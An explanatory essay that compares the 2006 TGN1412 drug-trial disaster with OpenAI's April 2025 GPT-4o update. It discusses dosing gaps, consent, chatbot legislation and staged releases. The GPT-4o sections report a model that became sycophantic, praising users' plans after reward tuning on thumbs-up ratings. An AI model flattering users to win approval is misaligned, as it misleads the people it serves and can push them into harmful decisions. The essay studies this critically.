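TGN1412 was an antibody that the company TeGenero hoped to use against autoimmune diseases and a type of blood cancer. It activated T cells, which are part of the immune system. Attarwala (2010) reports in *TGN1412* that monkeys had tolerated weekly doses of 50 mg per kilogram of body weight for at least four weeks. The first human dose was 0.1 mg per kilogram, 500 times lower.

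*Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006) is an account by the doctors who treated the volunteers. On 13 March 2006, eight healthy men in London received infusions ten minutes apart, six of the drug and two of a placebo. Five of the six given the drug developed a severe headache 50 to 90 minutes after their infusion, and all six had back pain within 95 minutes. They were having a cytokine storm, in which the immune system releases a flood of signalling molecules that inflame the whole body. Within 12 to 16 hours they were critically ill, with lung injury and kidney failure. All six survived, but two needed intensive organ support for 8 and 16 days.

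The starting dose was low only compared with what monkeys could tolerate. A 500-fold safety margin is reassuring if animals and people react alike, but here they did not. A massage company that sets its first pressure from tests on a mannequin, or a chatbot company that relies on simulated users, similarly assumes that results from a stand-in will hold for people.

A longer gap between infusions would have limited the damage even at this dose. The Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007) puts the last of the six drug infusions at 9 a.m., about when the first man could have begun to feel ill. Attarwala writes that the first man was showing symptoms by then, which is consistent with the recorded times but not proven by them. Waiting two hours after the first man's infusion would probably have spared the other five.

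The planned blood tests couldn't have helped either. Under the protocol, samples taken eight hours after the infusion went to an outside laboratory, so doctors didn't have the results while the men were getting worse. A company that changes a chatbot every week but measures its effects with a monthly survey has the same problem.

### What the reviewers didn't ask

The trial had a protocol, an information sheet for volunteers, and approval from both the British drug regulator and an ethics committee. The Royal Statistical Society reconstructed what the reviewers had asked. The regulator's medical assessor did not question the use of healthy volunteers, the gap between infusions or the plan for dealing with a cytokine storm. The ethics committee asked why the payment was so high and wanted a simpler information sheet. It also asked for an immunologist's opinion and received a reply on TeGenero's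 headed paper, in which the risk of a cytokine storm was described as low but impossible to exclude. The committee did not ask why eight people would get their infusions within two hours.

The information sheet told volunteers that the doses would be staggered "for practical reasons". As far as the society knew, nobody had explicitly told them that only two of the eight would get the placebo.

A government expert group proposed changes within months. Pharmafile's *Tighter safeguards proposed for high-risk clinical trials* lists 22 interim recommendations. One was that in similar trials, one person should get the first dose and the others should wait long enough for a reaction to develop. The group's final report also recommended outside expert advice on applications to test higher-risk drugs, according to PharmaTimes' *Final ESG report recommends new safeguards for first-in-man trials*. The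 Royal Statistical Society wanted researchers to justify the gap between volunteers, predict how many adverse reactions would occur at each dose, and insure every healthy volunteer.

Europe's first guideline on the subject followed in 2007. It was revised in 2017 in response to another disaster, the January 2016 trial of BIA 10-2474 in Rennes. One volunteer died and five others went to hospital, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *EMA publishes revised guidelines to reduce risk in first-in-human clinical trials*. Under the revised guideline, researchers should dose one person before the others in every cohort, including the later cohorts that receive higher doses.

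### What OpenAI tested before the GPT-4o update

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively agreeable. On 29 April, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, and on 2 May it explained how that had happened. Training adjusts a model towards answers that score well on several *reward signals*, and OpenAI had added a new one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

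Test results supported releasing the model. It did well on offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions, and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users got the new version. OpenAI uses A/B tests to compare thumbs ratings, preferences between answers and how much people use the model. A flattering chatbot could plausibly score well on all three measures.

The warning that OpenAI overruled came from expert testers who had not been told to look for sycophancy. Some were more worried about the change in tone and style. OpenAI was already researching emotional reliance but had not included this work in its release process. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users.

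The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust its measurements over its testers. This is fair, but the testers' warning would have been hard to act on, because a company that stopped every launch when a few testers felt uneasy would release very little. If OpenAI had defined sycophancy as a harm event and set a limit for it, it could have responded to the testers' unease by measuring sycophancy instead of debating the warning.

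OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April and concluded by Sunday that the model was behaving badly. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then changed its rules so that problems with a model's personality can block a launch even if users like the model in an A/B test. It also said it was adding tests for sycophancy to the launch process. It promised to announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations, and to let users opt in to testing some models early, in an "alpha" phase. These changes resemble trial rules, but OpenAI can relax them on its own, whereas a drug company that wants to shorten the safety review between doses has to submit a formal amendment to its protocol.

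### How far the comparison goes

A safe test needs both a defined harm and enough time to see it. OpenAI tried the new version on a small group first, which the TGN1412 team had not done, but it had no measure of sycophancy to check. The TGN1412 team had named a cytokine storm as a possible harm and planned to watch for it, but it left no time for the symptoms to appear before the next infusion.

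The cases differ greatly in severity. OpenAI could also restore the old model within a day, whereas doctors can't take back an infusion. But restoring the software doesn't undo everything that happened in the meantime, such as a user leaving a job on the model's encouragement.

Harm from a chatbot is also harder to attribute. All six men who got TGN1412 became critically ill within a day, which left little doubt about the cause. A ChatGPT user who made an impulsive decision that weekend might have made it anyway. OpenAI gave no estimate of how many people the update harmed, and a reliable estimate would require comparing users who got the update with similar users who kept the old version.

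### Consent to a product experiment

OpenAI describes its alpha phase as opt-in but doesn't say the same of its A/B tests. It also didn't announce the April update properly, because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. So users whose chatbot suddenly praised all their plans had little reason to suspect that the software had changed.

Asking for consent could spoil an experiment by revealing which level people were getting. The Royal Statistical Society recommends a standard for drug trials, called "open protocol, hidden allocation", that largely avoids this. Researchers tell volunteers everything about the design except which treatment each of them will get. The massage company could tell customers that the pressure will vary between levels 1 and 4 over six visits, what harm it is watching for and how to leave the experiment, without revealing the level on any particular day.

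Consent also changes who takes part. People who volunteer to test a friendlier chatbot probably like friendly chatbots, so their approval is weak evidence about everyone else. A company would still have to watch ordinary users closely after launch.

Consent doesn't make an experiment safe. The TGN1412 volunteers had an information sheet, but they couldn't weigh a danger that the experts had underestimated. A chatbot user who ticked a box about "personality improvements" would be no better able to weigh such a danger.

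### Letting users set the level

In its first account, OpenAI argued that a single default can't suit 500 million people and promised a choice of personalities. The warmth and enthusiasm settings of December 2025 extend that choice. Settings like these can replace much of the search for the right level, because users can undo a bad choice themselves.

This works well for massage pressure, because too much hurts immediately, but less well for harm that comes late or feels pleasant. For example, someone who is becoming too attached to a warm chatbot may be very unlikely to turn down its warmth.

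The company also still has to decide the dial's highest setting. OpenAI offers control only "to the extent that it is safe and feasible". Half of all massage customers would stop the robot at level 5. Those who choose that level may well tolerate it better, but the company can't know this without testing it on people who choose it.

Settings also need a stable meaning. If an update makes a chatbot more agreeable, a user who has always left warmth on Default gets a higher level of it without changing the setting. This is like a drug company changing the strength of a tablet but not its label. To prevent this, a chatbot company could remeasure the warmth of every setting after each update.

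### What lawmakers have proposed

Recent American laws and bills on chatbots affect experiments mostly indirectly. California's SB 243, passed in 2025, requires platforms to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind minors to take breaks, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026). A 2026 bill, SB 1119, would require companion chatbot operators to undergo annual independent audits, according to an analysis from the California Legislature. A trial's safety committee can step in while the trial is running, but an annual audit can uncover a bad launch only after it is too late to stop it.

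Proposals about data come closest to informed consent. In January 2026, three advocacy groups published a model law, the *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026). A summary by Fairplay, one of the groups, says companies would need consent to train models on adults' chats and that the law would limit emotional profiling without consent (*People First Chatbot Bill*, 2026). The Consumer Federation of America (2026), another of the groups, has posted the text of a July 2026 federal bill with a similar requirement for training.

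These rules govern what a company may learn from users' chats but don't restrict experiments on users. A company could get every adult's consent to training and still make the chatbot warmer for a million people without telling them. Consent rules for data could also hinder safety research. A 2026 Arizona bill, *chatbot regulations; personal data; requirements*, avoids part of this problem by excluding tests for risks to users from its definition of training.

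*2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) sorts the year's bills by subject. Its categories include testing, independent audits and designs that maximise engagement, but not consent to experiments. A bill listed under another category could still cover such experiments.

### When lighter rules are enough

Applying every trial rule to every product change would be excessive. Industry groups already say this about audits. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reports that one of them, the American Innovators Network, considers the costs of SB 1119 disproportionate for start-ups. The objection would be stronger if a company needed an outside committee's approval for a minor change, such as shortening a massage by a minute.

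Drug trials also vary their precautions with the risk. The European Medicines Agency bases precautions on the uncertainty and the possible harm, and lets researchers skip dosing one volunteer before the others if they have a clear scientific reason. The Royal Statistical Society would allow researchers to dose volunteers simultaneously if they can show that the risk is low enough. It wants the drug company and the regulator to rate that risk separately before the trial.

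For the massage company, proportionate rules might look like this:

| What the company wants to try | Likely harm | Reasonable protection |
|---|---|---|
| A level the customer has already tolerated, at a new time of day | A few unpleasant minutes | Tell the customer, and provide a "softer" button |
| A higher level that no customer has tried | Pain the next day | Consent, a written harm event, and one customer first with a day's wait |
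| A pressure near the known limit for bruising | Injury | No experiments on customers without outside review |

Someone has to judge the risk in advance, and may judge it wrongly. An adviser in the TGN1412 trial called the risk of a cytokine storm low, and OpenAI expected a subtle update. One lesson OpenAI drew was that there is no such thing as a small launch. It is therefore safer to base an exemption on earlier results with the same level than on the developer's expectations.

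The number of users also matters. Suppose a new chatbot personality seriously harms one user in 10,000. A test with 10,000 people has a 37% chance of including nobody who is harmed, and one or two cases would be easy to miss. If 500 million people then used it, about 50,000 would be seriously harmed. A company with that many users should therefore expand a release in stages, with time to look for harm after each one, even if it expects only mild effects.
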